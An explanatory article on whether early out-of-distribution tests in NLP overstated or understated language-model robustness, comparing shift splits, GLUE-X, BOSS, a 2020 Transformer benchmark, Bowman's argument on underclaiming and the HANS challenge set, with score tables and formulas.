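# Did early out-of-distribution tests overstate or understate the robustness of language models?

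## What a shift split measures and how it can mislead

Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to keep doing a task well on text that differs from the text it learned from. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews may score well on other product reviews but poorly on tweets or complaints to an airline. Before 2022, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) mostly estimated this kind of robustness by training a language model on one dataset, testing it on a second dataset for the same task, and comparing the scores. The pairing of a training set with a deliberately different test set is called a shift split. Researchers still disagree about whether these experiments made language models look more or less robust than they were. Much of the disagreement arises because a fall in score between two datasets has several possible causes.

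### The basic test

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on product reviews and tested it on film reviews. They used T5-large, a model with about 740 million parameters that Google had pretrained on general text. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of one task, using 30,000 Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product. One-star reviews counted as negative, three-star as neutral and five-star as positive, and the researchers dropped reviews with two or four stars. The model correctly classified 90.94% of Amazon reviews outside the training set and 75.16% of sentences from film reviews in a dataset called SST.

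Here Amazon is the source dataset, which supplies the training examples, and 90.94 is the in-distribution (ID) score. SST is the target dataset, which is used only for testing, and 75.16 is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The score falls by 15.78 points. The relative drop, which is that fall as a share of the ID score, is 17.4%. Some papers report the drop in points and others report the relative drop, so the unit needs checking each time.

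The same T5-large, with no further training, got 92.69% right on IMDb, another collection of film reviews, which is 1.75 points more than on Amazon. A researcher would have reported no loss in moving from products to films if they had picked IMDb as the target, but a serious weakness if they had picked SST. Both targets are about films, so the change of subject cannot by itself explain the drop on SST. An IMDb review averages about 229 words and is either positive or negative, while an SST item is a single sentence of about 19 words and can also be neutral.

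A single-pair evaluation is an experiment that uses one source dataset and one or a few target datasets, with no stated rule for choosing them. Yuan and colleagues surveyed earlier work and concluded that researchers had mostly chosen datasets by rough judgement and popularity. Their list of 25 works supports this. Eight of the nine works on sentiment used IMDb or an altered version of it. All twelve works on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, used the MNLI dataset.

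A popular dataset was a practical choice because it was free and already labelled, and other people had published scores on it. The label names had to match because a classifier that can output only "positive" or "negative" has to be tested on a dataset with those same labels. Researchers still use this design. For example, the experiments in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) go from SST-2, the two-label version of SST, to tweets, Yelp reviews, customer reviews and financial news.

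Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, give the usual formal account. Training data come from one probability distribution and OOD data from a shifted one. The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the rule that links an input to its label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Under that assumption, the drop from ID to OOD score shows how well the model generalizes. Li and colleagues warn that some ways of producing test data break the assumption. The word "distribution" is also loose for text, because it is hard to write down a probability model of natural language. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) gives this as one reason the definition of OOD data is less clear-cut in NLP than elsewhere in machine learning.

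### Four causes of the same fall

Suppose that a model trained on product reviews scores 90 on product reviews and 75 on film reviews. Four different things could produce the missing 15 points:

- the model fails to carry over what it learned;
- the film reviews are harder for any model;
- the labels mean something else in the film dataset;
- chance, in the sampling of the test or in the training of the model, opened the gap.

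Only a failure to carry over is a lack of robustness.

If a second model, trained on film reviews, scores 90 on film reviews, then the target is no harder than the source, and the product-trained model's 15-point drop is entirely a failure of this kind. Perhaps that model relied on words like "refund" and "broke", which are associated with bad reviews of kettles but rarely occur in film reviews. Li and colleagues use the term "biased features" for such cues, which predict the label in the source dataset but have no general connection with it.

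If the film-trained model also scores 75, the product-trained model has lost nothing by being trained on product text instead of film text. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, consider the same fall from 90 to 75. They ask whether it is still a severe problem if a model trained on the target would have scored 80, only 5 points higher. If that model would have scored only 70, the model trained on the source has done better. They therefore use two measures: the source drop, which is the fall from the model's source score, and the target drop, which is its shortfall against a target-trained model.

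Real cases of unequal difficulty are easy to find. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports tests of classifiers that separate human from machine writing, using two datasets, PAN CLEF and COLING. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF scored 96.94 on that dataset but 67.23 on COLING (the scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms). Classifiers trained on COLING scored between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, about the same as on COLING itself. The paper suggests that COLING produces more robust models because it is more varied. That may be true, but even classifiers trained on COLING score only about 80 on it. If that is about the best score to expect on COLING, more than half of the first classifier's 30-point fall would have come from COLING being harder.

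People also score lower out of distribution. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed human annotators a few examples from the source dataset and then had them label the target datasets. The human average was 87.10 in distribution and 80.14 out of distribution. Part of that 7-point fall is presumably because the target datasets are harder, and part could also be because the annotators were unfamiliar with the new labelling rules.

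Differences in those rules can produce the whole 15-point drop. Suppose the target dataset holds 1,000 film reviews, and the model judges 900 of them correctly by the standard it learned from Amazon. If the film dataset labels 150 of those 900 differently, because its annotators call a lukewarm review negative where Amazon's stars make it neutral, the model gets credit for only 750. Its score is 75, even though it carried over everything it was taught. Amazon's labels come from buyers' star ratings, while SST's come from annotators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, which Yuan and colleagues divided into five equal bands, keeping the bottom, middle and top. "Neutral" may therefore not mean the same thing in both datasets.

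Chance alone is likely to produce such a large drop only when the test is small. A model that is right on 90% of all film reviews will score 75% or lower on a random sample of 20 about once in 23 tries. Most published tests are larger. The SST test in the T5-large experiment has 1,067 sentences, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either side of the score, far too little to explain a drop of 15.78 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that their very large targets, one of which has 4 million reviews, reduce the uncertainty further. A larger test doesn't remove variation from training, though. Each training run starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models, which may perform similarly on the source but differently on the target.

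Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned a similar list of causes into arithmetic. Their opening case is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It learned from West Virginia and is right for 70% of people there, but for only 61% in Maryland. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of people in the two states, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on a person of type $x$ under each state's facts. Let $S$ be a distribution over the types that are common in both. Then the rise in error splits into three terms:

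$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big) + E_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first bracket is large when Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. The middle term is large when the same type of person has a different chance of having a job in the two states, which corresponds to a change in what the label means. The last bracket covers people who were rare or absent in the model's training data. To find $S$, the researchers train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart and give the most weight to the cases it cannot assign to either one.

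This helps, but it does not isolate robustness. An unfamiliar case can also be a hard one, and the last bracket combines the two effects because the method never uses a model trained on the target. Cai and colleagues also concede that the division between the first and last brackets can be somewhat arbitrary. They tested the method on census tables and satellite images, not on text. A classifier could probably tell tweets from legal contracts easily, in which case there would be hardly any overlap between the two on which to compare performance.

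### The dispute

A test overstates robustness if it makes a model look more robust than it is, and understates it in the opposite case. Yang and colleagues argued that earlier evaluations overstated robustness because most covered only one task or a few, which was too little to expose the models' limits and led to "inflated test accuracy". Yuan and colleagues made a more specific criticism, arguing that many targets resembled their sources so closely that there was hardly any shift, and that others were too easy to be informative.

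Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, find that challenge sets are useful for diagnosis but tend to exaggerate how fragile models are, and that a large drop in performance often reflects a move to harder text. Challenge sets are test sets built or filtered to contain cases that models are expected to fail, and much of the evidence for fragile models came from them. A well-known one is HANS, whose NLI items include many pairs of sentences that share their words even though one does not follow from the other. Some challenge sets are adversarially collected, meaning that people wrote or kept the items because a particular model got them wrong.

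These claims are compatible, since they can be true of different pairs of datasets. But neither side can settle the question from the size of the drop in score, and a small drop is as ambiguous as a large one. If a model scores 90 on its source dataset and 89 on its target, it may be robust, or the two datasets may be so similar that the test was too mild to show anything. The target may also be easy. If a model trained on the target would have scored 97, the first model is 8 points short of that, even though its score dropped by only one. T5-large, for example, scored 92.69 on IMDb. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the shift from Amazon to IMDb is too weak to be a test, but someone with a higher opinion of the model could take it as success.

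### GLUE-X and BOSS

Two suites of tests were meant to replace the single pair, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still names both as the benchmarks that advanced OOD evaluation for language. GLUE-X keeps the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, so models already fine-tuned for GLUE can take the new tests without further training. Yang and colleagues added 15 target datasets by their own count, some of which serve two tasks. Most are popular public datasets from other domains whose labels match those of the source, and one is a new set of about 300,000 items made from high-school English exams. Across the 21 pretrained models they tested, the average relative drop was 20.05%. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62.

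The experiment with Amazon and SST comes from BOSS, a suite built by Yuan and colleagues. It has five tasks, each with one source dataset and three targets, chosen because they differed from the source and caused large drops in performance. Four of the 15 targets are adversarial. The team tested fine-tuned models and also larger models using in-context learning, in which the model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and its parameters do not change.

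| Task | What the model has to do | GLUE-X: source → targets | BOSS: source → targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Judge whether a text is positive or negative (in BOSS also neutral) | SST-2 → IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | Amazon → DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
| Toxicity | Judge whether a comment is abusive | none | Civil Comments → AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
| Inference (NLI) | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI → MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, SICK; RTE → SciTail, HANS | MNLI → ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
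| Entity recognition | Find names in a text and sort them into people, places and so on | none | Few-NERD → CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| Question answering | In GLUE-X, judge whether a sentence answers a question; in BOSS, mark the answer in a passage | QNLI → NewsQA | SQuAD → AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |
| Paraphrase | Judge whether two sentences mean the same | MRPC → QQP, Twitter; QQP → MRPC, Twitter | none |
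| Similarity | Rate how close two sentences are in meaning | STS-B → SICK | none |
| Acceptability | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | CoLA → Grammar Test | none |

Both suites train T5-large on sentiment, but they report very different drops under shift. In GLUE-X, the model scores 95.41 on its source and averages 93.83 over the four targets, a drop of 1.58 points. In BOSS, its score drops by 15.78 points on SST, 41.04 on the tweets of SemEval and 43.56 on DynaSent, which was collected adversarially. Both suites include the SST and Amazon review collections, but GLUE-X trains on SST and tests on Amazon with two labels, while BOSS trains on Amazon and tests on SST with three.

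## The case that earlier test sets were too easy

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets and concluded that pretrained Transformers were "moderately robust". Transformers are the type of neural network behind BERT, T5 and almost every language model since. Yang's and Yuan's teams reported much larger drops in performance two and three years later. If both teams are right that earlier tests were too easy, the 2020 results should show signs of it.

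### The 2020 benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted shifts that might occur in ordinary use, so they left out adversarial examples, which they considered "often disconnected from real-world performance concerns". They made some shifts by dividing datasets according to their metadata. They divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product type, the NLI pairs in MNLI by genre, and the reading-comprehension dataset ReCoRD by news outlet (CNN or the Daily Mail). They also divided STS-B, a sentence-similarity dataset, into two sets of captions (Images and MSRvid) and two sets of news text (Headlines and MSRpar). They made another shift by pairing SST-2, which contains short verdicts by professional critics, with IMDb, a separately made dataset for the same task that contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers.

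The models ranged from a bag of words, which ignores word order, through LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa are similar Transformers, but RoBERTa was trained on more text. The table gives the change in each model's score, in points, from its source to its target. STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Source → target | LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
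|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, average of 12 pairs of cuisines | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| MNLI: telephone → letters | – | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| MNLI: telephone → face-to-face | – | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | −9.5 | −4.4 | −2.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | −26.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| ReCoRD: CNN → Daily Mail | – | −6.6 | +0.7 |
| ReCoRD: Daily Mail → CNN | – | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| STS-B: Images → MSRvid | −37.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
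| STS-B: MSRvid → Images | −40.2 | −6.6 | −4.6 |
| STS-B: Headlines → MSRpar | −68.1 | −17.1 | −15.8 |
| STS-B: MSRpar → Headlines | −36.5 | −5.8 | −2.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues reported a noticeable drop in performance for STS-B, ReCoRD and the SST-2/IMDb pair, and a minor one for Yelp, MNLI and Amazon. The change from one cuisine to another in the Yelp tests is barely a shift. BERT Base lost 0.8 points on average over the twelve pairs of cuisines, and so did the LSTM, which had no pretraining beyond its word vectors. Nearly all the Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test had 500 reviews. The margin of error would then be about 2.6 points either side of a score, and BERT Base never lost more than 2.0.

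On Amazon reviews, where the model had to predict a rating of one to five stars, BERT Base held up well between men's, women's and baby clothing but struggled when trained on baby clothing and tested on music. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that such an extreme shift is closer to domain adaptation, a separate problem in which the model also learns from data in the target domain. They still list Amazon among the datasets with minor performance drops.

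BERT Base loses only about four points when it trains on SST-2 and is tested on IMDb, or the reverse. It scores 91.9 on SST-2 and 91.8 on IMDb when it trains on each, so the two datasets are about equally hard for it and the loss comes from the change of dataset. On ReCoRD, a BERT Base trained on CNN scores 6.6 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, but one trained on the Daily Mail also does better on CNN, by 3.6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two test sets differ in difficulty. On the Daily Mail, the model trained on CNN scores 46.7, only 1.5 points below the 48.2 of the model trained on the Daily Mail.

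The largest loss comes from training on Headlines and testing on MSRpar, where BERT Base falls from 87.0 to 69.9. A BERT Base trained on MSRpar scores 78.8, so 8.2 of the 17.1 points lost reflect a harder test set and the other 8.9 reflect a failure to carry over what the model learned from headlines.

The LSTM results help to distinguish a robust model from a mild test. From Images to MSRvid, the LSTM fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. The shift cut the LSTM's score by about half, so it was not mild, and RoBERTa's result is good evidence of robustness. The Yelp test, by contrast, could not show that BERT was any more robust than an LSTM. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pretrained Transformers "can generalize across a variety of distribution shifts" at the end of a paragraph that relies mainly on Amazon, MNLI and Yelp, but the STS-B captions would have supported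 that conclusion better.

### Too few tasks

Yang and colleagues blame inflated scores on the small number of tasks in earlier evaluations. They add that ordinary held-out accuracy also overestimates performance, because a model can rely on patterns that happen to hold throughout one dataset. They suspect that pretrained models' high GLUE scores are "relatively superficial".

Adding a task to an evaluation could raise the average as easily as lower it, so testing on few tasks overstates robustness only if researchers usually picked the tasks on which models lose least. The GLUE-X results support that premise for sentiment analysis. T5-large lost only 1.58 points across the four sentiment targets, but its average over all eight tasks fell 14.89 points, from 87.70 to 72.81. If the eight tasks count equally, it lost an average of about 16.8 points on the other seven. Testing it on sentiment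 alone would have missed almost all of the loss.

GLUE-X and Hendrycks and colleagues both tested RoBERTa-large, so their results can be compared directly. The model's average relative drop in GLUE-X is 18.46%. In the table above, the shift from Headlines to MSRpar produces a relative drop of 17.3%, but every other shift produces a drop below 5%. So the same model looks far more fragile in GLUE-X than in the 2020 benchmark.

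Coverage explains only part of this difference. Hendrycks and colleagues covered four kinds of task, including similarity and reading comprehension, which was broad for the time. Their results are mild mostly because of how they divided the data into in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets. Both benchmarks use MNLI, for example, but Hendrycks and colleagues trained on one genre of it and tested on another, while Yang and colleagues also tested on SNLI and SICK, which other researchers had collected separately.

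The average relative drop of 20.05% in GLUE-X also reflects more than natural shifts. Yang and colleagues distinguish their work from challenge datasets, which they see as concerning stability more than generalization, but one of their two out-of-distribution test sets for the RTE task, HANS, is a challenge set. Their human annotators also scored lower on the out-of-distribution test sets, so some of the drop probably reflects harder material. Even so, the figure is enough to show that a finding of robustness on one mild task does not extend to the others.

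### Too similar and too mild

Yuan and colleagues argue that the distribution shifts in earlier tests "commonly lack adequate challenges". Their list of 25 such works includes GLUE-X, which they criticize for choosing datasets by popularity without a systematic procedure. One of GLUE-X's out-of-distribution test sets for MNLI is the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which contains different genres from the training data. Yuan and colleagues left that part out of BOSS because they found it too similar to the matched part.

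To put a number on similarity, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. They averaged the vectors of each dataset and took the cosine of the angle between the averages. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average vectors of datasets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = 100 \cdot \frac{\bar a \cdot \bar b}{\lVert \bar a \rVert \, \lVert \bar b \rVert}$$

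A value of 100 means that the averages point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. SST and IMDb score 84.62, while MNLI and ANLI, an adversarially collected NLI dataset that Yuan and colleagues chose as a target, score 16.27. By this measure, researchers who trained on SST and tested on IMDb, or the reverse, were testing on data similar to their training data.

Their second piece of evidence comes from sentiment analysis. They took a T5-large model trained on Amazon data, which scores 90.94 on that source, and tested it on six possible target datasets.

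| Target | Text | Score | Change in points | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 95.63 | +4.69 | no |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.69 | +1.75 | no |
| Yelp | Reviews from the Yelp website | 89.25 | −1.69 | no |
| SST | Single sentences from film reviews | 75.16 | −15.78 | yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | −41.04 | yes |
| DynaSent | Adversarially collected sentences | 47.38 | −43.56 | yes |

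The scores on DSC and IMDb make the model look somewhat better than it is, because both datasets have only two labels and so never test whether it can recognise a neutral review. Yelp has three labels, like the source dataset, and the model's score still drops by only 1.69 points.

The popular targets are at the mild end of this range. Of the nine sentiment studies in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, almost all used IMDb in some form, and seven used Yelp. Five, including those by Hendrycks's and Yang's teams, used only reviews, from some combination of SST, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. A team that chose its targets from this group could expect a small loss or none. Only three of the nine used the SemEval tweets, on which T5-large lost 41 points.

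These trials all used models trained on Amazon data, whereas many earlier researchers trained on SST or IMDb, so the figures do not apply exactly to the earlier work. But the small drops in performance for models trained on SST-2, in both the 2020 benchmark and GLUE-X, also suggest that the earlier tests were too easy.

Some popular pairs of training and test sets in NLI were equally easy. A T5-large trained on MNLI scores 89.40 on MNLI and 87.32 on SNLI, whose premises are photo captions. SNLI was often paired with MNLI, and it is one of the out-of-distribution test sets in GLUE-X.

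Test sets with mild shifts also make it hard to compare models or training methods. If a model loses 1.69 points on Yelp, a method that improves robustness can recover at most 1.69 points, which is easy to confuse with noise. On DynaSent, it could recover up to 43 points. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of such methods relied on non-standard benchmarks and may have been inaccurate for that reason.

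The reputation of BOSS rests on this difference. *Robustness in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey of mitigation strategies and metrics, still introduces it as an effort to build a "more challenging and holistic" suite. BOSS is more challenging, but its makers designed it to be, which complicates any comparison with earlier tests.

### Choosing targets by the size of the drop

For each task, Yuan and colleagues first chose a large and varied source dataset. They removed candidate test sets whose text came from the same place as the source or resembled it too closely, then ran a source-trained model on the rest and kept the ones on which its performance dropped most. In toxicity detection, four candidates reached this last step. A model trained on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, scored 87.15 on its source, 57.47 on AdvCivil, 63.77 on Implicit Hate, 68.83 on ToxiGen and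 80.43 on Hate Speech. Yuan and colleagues discarded Hate Speech because it looked the least challenging.

One objection is that this procedure guarantees large drops. The six sentiment candidates average 75.0, which is 15.9 points below the source. The three in BOSS average 57.5, while the three left out average 92.5, which is higher than the score on the source. The same model could therefore show a loss of 33.5 points or a gain of 1.6, depending on which three datasets are chosen. Yuan and colleagues publish scores that allow the same calculation for the other tasks.

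| Task | Source score | All candidates | Chosen for BOSS | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 92.5 |
| Toxicity | 87.2 | 72.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 62.9 | 45.5 | 76.0 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 64.7 | 50.8 | 75.2 |

Across the five tasks, the model lost an average of 21.7 points on the candidate test sets and 33.8 on those chosen for BOSS. The selection therefore accounts for a little over a third of the 33.8-point drop.

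Yuan and colleagues have a fair answer to this. Most of the drop was there before they selected any datasets, and outside sentiment analysis the model lost between 8 and 18 points even on the candidates they left out. Of the 13 candidates left out in the other four tasks, they rejected only four because the model did too well. The other nine shared a text source with another dataset or resembled the source dataset too closely. In entity recognition, their selection even made the drop smaller, because they excluded CrossNER, which comes from Wikipedia like the source dataset, and kept CoNLL, on which the model scores 2.5 points higher.

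The drops also occur in a larger model than the one used for the selection. T5-3B, a version of T5 about four times as large, scores 90.63 on Amazon after training on the same reviews, but 74.13 on SST, 50.93 on SemEval and 51.11 on DynaSent.

A benchmark also doesn't have to be a fair sample of the world. Its makers may want it to separate good models from bad ones, and a test set on which every model does well can't do that. For the same reason, examiners drop questions that every candidate answers correctly.

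That defence works for BOSS as an instrument for comparing models, but the average drop is still not an estimate of how much a model typically loses on unfamiliar text, just as the average mark on a deliberately hard exam is a poor measure of how much of the syllabus a student knows. A company that wants to run its product-review classifier on a new kind of text would get a better idea of what to expect from all six sentiment candidates than from the three hardest. Even those six are only the ones Yuan and colleagues found, and in toxicity detection they built one candidate themselves by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from the source dataset.

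So the selection can show that harder test sets existed and that researchers often passed them over, but not that the harder sets measure a model's robustness more accurately than the easier ones.

### Similar in meaning, far apart in score

The complaint that earlier pairs were too similar holds only if similarity makes a test easy. The sentiment candidates cast doubt on this. Yelp and DynaSent have a similarity of 88.99, more than SST and IMDb, but the Amazon-trained T5-large scores 89.25 on Yelp and 47.38 on DynaSent. The average meaning of the text can't be the main reason for this 42-point difference.

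Question answering provides an even clearer case. The source dataset is SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Of the seven candidates, AdversarialQA is the most similar to SQuAD, with a similarity of 96.29, yet the model's score falls about 42 points, from 93.14 on SQuAD to 51.19. The least similar is SQuAD Shifts, at 42.83, which follows the same procedure as SQuAD but takes passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon as well as Wikipedia. The model scores 89.02 on it, a drop of about 4 points.

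The other tasks show no consistent pattern. The correlation between a dataset's similarity to the source and the model's score is about −0.4 across the seven toxicity candidates and about −0.5 across the seven question answering candidates, so in both tasks the model tended to do worse on the more similar datasets. The correlation is weakly positive in NLI, at about 0.3. It is strong only in entity recognition, at about 0.9, and that figure is based on four datasets. All of these figures are imprecise because there are so few datasets, but they give little reason to treat similarity as a measure of how hard a test is.

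Yuan and colleagues did not apply the criterion evenly either. They excluded SNLI for its similarity to MNLI, although the score was only 47.42, and they rejected Natural Questions, which scored 73.50 against SQuAD. Yet they kept WANLI at 85.23, AdvCivil at 95.17 and AdversarialQA at 96.29. Their reason is that all three derive from the source dataset for their task, so some resemblance is to be expected. That is reasonable, but it means that a similarity of 84.62 between SST and IMDb is not enough to disqualify that pair.

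One could defend the measure as only ever a filter against near-duplicates. An average over thousands of vectors mostly reflects what the texts are about, so two sets of restaurant reviews will have similar averages even if one is full of plain praise and the other of sarcasm and mixed feelings. That difference is still a shift, and the sarcasm causes the model to make errors, but SimCSE barely detects it.

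This reply supports a somewhat different version of the complaint. If a change of topic seldom makes a model fail, the problem with the earlier sentiment tests is that they changed little else. Reviews of Italian restaurants mention different dishes from reviews of American ones, but customers complain about slow service in much the same words. SST and SemEval also change the length and style of the text, and T5-large does much worse on them. The earlier tests would then be too easy because they varied the wrong thing, and their similarity score would be irrelevant.

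A defender of the models could read the same evidence as a sign of robustness. The model answers questions about Reddit posts almost as well as questions about Wikipedia, which should reassure anyone who worries that it will fail on unfamiliar subjects. By Yuan and colleagues' own measure, SQuAD Shifts is the largest shift among the question-answering candidates, and the model's performance barely dropped on it. They left it out because it was the least challenging. A rule that excludes test sets when the model does well on them will exclude evidence of robustness along with tests that are too easy.

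Telling whether a model is robust or the test set is just easy requires another model for comparison. The 2020 benchmark included an LSTM for this purpose. If a shift sharply lowers a weaker model's score but not a stronger model's, that is evidence that the stronger model is robust. The published trials of the BOSS candidate datasets report scores for only one source-trained model per task, so they do not allow this comparison for SQuAD Shifts or Yelp.

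### Which earlier tests were too easy

The survey that Yuan and colleagues offer as evidence of poor practice also lists many hard tests. Eight of the twelve works on NLI used ANLI or HANS. Three of the seven on question answering used both NewsQA and SearchQA, and a fourth used an adversarial version of SQuAD. The surveyed works had already used eight of the 15 targets in BOSS: SST, SemEval, ANLI, WANLI, CoNLL, WNUT, NewsQA and SearchQA.

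These tests look hard. The MNLI-trained T5-large scores 36.19 on ANLI, where random guessing among the three labels would score about 33. The SQuAD-trained model scores 37.47 on SearchQA, down from 93.14 on SQuAD. A researcher who relied on such datasets before 2022 would have concluded that language models were not very robust.

The complaint therefore fits sentiment analysis best, where models were usually tested on other collections of reviews and the measured drops in performance were small. In NLI, it fits the papers that paired MNLI with SNLI or with MNLI's own mismatched section, but these were a minority in the survey. The survey includes only two papers each on toxicity detection and entity recognition, too few to show what was usual.

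The proportions in the survey are only a rough guide to the field, because Yuan and colleagues drew it from the references of two earlier review papers and present a subset of what they found. They also classify at least one paper in a way that favours their argument. They list the 2020 benchmark under sentiment analysis alone, with SST-2, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon, and leave out its other three datasets, including STS-B, where BERT Base lost 17.1 points.

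One part of their criticism applies to every task, however. Without a stated rule for choosing target datasets, the result depends on who chooses them. In 2021, a researcher testing the robustness of an MNLI-trained model could have followed normal practice by using either SNLI or ANLI. They could have concluded that the model was robust after a loss of 2 points on SNLI, or that it was broken after a loss of 53 points on ANLI. The first conclusion would probably have overstated the model's robustness. Whether the second would have been accurate depends on how to interpret the model's score of 36 on ANLI, which was collected adversarially.

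## The case that earlier test sets exaggerated failure

T5-large scored 36 on ANLI, which is little better than guessing. The ANLI test set contains only items that a model got wrong, and Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that we can't infer much about a model's ability from its score on such a test.

Bowman, an NLP researcher who helped create SNLI and MNLI, uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems sound much less capable than they are. He sees it as an overreaction to hype. Models had repeatedly done well on a benchmark and then failed simple follow-up tests, so researchers learned to distrust good results, and some made pessimistic claims that their evidence did not support. Bowman's evidence is mostly about how researchers report and cite failures, whereas Calderon and colleagues, who also think that challenge sets exaggerate fragility,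 measured many models.

### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman's first complaint is that researchers keep citing experiments in which a model failed, without naming the model, even after better models have appeared. His main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who wrote a program that added a distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage. The sentence shared words with the question but did not answer it. The added sentence did not fool people, but models often took their answer from it. ReasoNet, the best model in the experiment, scored 81 on ordinary SQuAD and 39 on the harder of two altered versions.

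BERT-Base, from 2018, scored 87 and 64 on the same two tests, and XLNet-Base, from 2019, scored 89 and 69. The drop had shrunk from 42 points to 20. Yet in 2020 Linzen cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers.

These figures show that the weakness had halved, but a sentence that people ignore still caused a large drop of twenty points. Bowman adds that there is no reason to expect the newest systems to fail in the way the 2017 ones did. This is a good reason to test them again, but it doesn't show that they would pass.

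Bowman's second example is the delay between a model's release and the papers that analyse its faults. He took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The typical lag was nearly three years. Readers of the literature on a problem will therefore compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. On the Winograd schemas in the SuperGLUE benchmark, a test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, scored 96%. Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman grants that careful analysis takes time and that researchers have good reasons to reuse a familiar model.

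He thinks the habit does practical harm. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

Challenge sets matter to this dispute because researchers often count them as out-of-distribution tests. Li and colleagues class HANS and the altered SQuAD passages as out-of-distribution data, along with text from new domains. They open their survey by citing failures on all of these as evidence that models lack a human-level understanding of language.

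### HANS and its three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI did well by taking shortcuts. An NLI item consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. They proposed three shortcuts, or heuristics, that would often give the right answer.

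| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Premise → hypothesis where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

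Training on MNLI does little to penalize these shortcuts. In its training set, the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on 2,158 items and the wrong answer on only 261.

To test whether models used the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it works and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. Where an item depended on a particular use of a verb, they picked verbs that appear in that use at least 50 times in the MNLI training data.

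They then tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence with an LSTM, SPINN uses a parse of the sentence, and only BERT had large-scale pretraining. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristics right (range over the three) | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
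| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT averaged about 55% accuracy across HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%.

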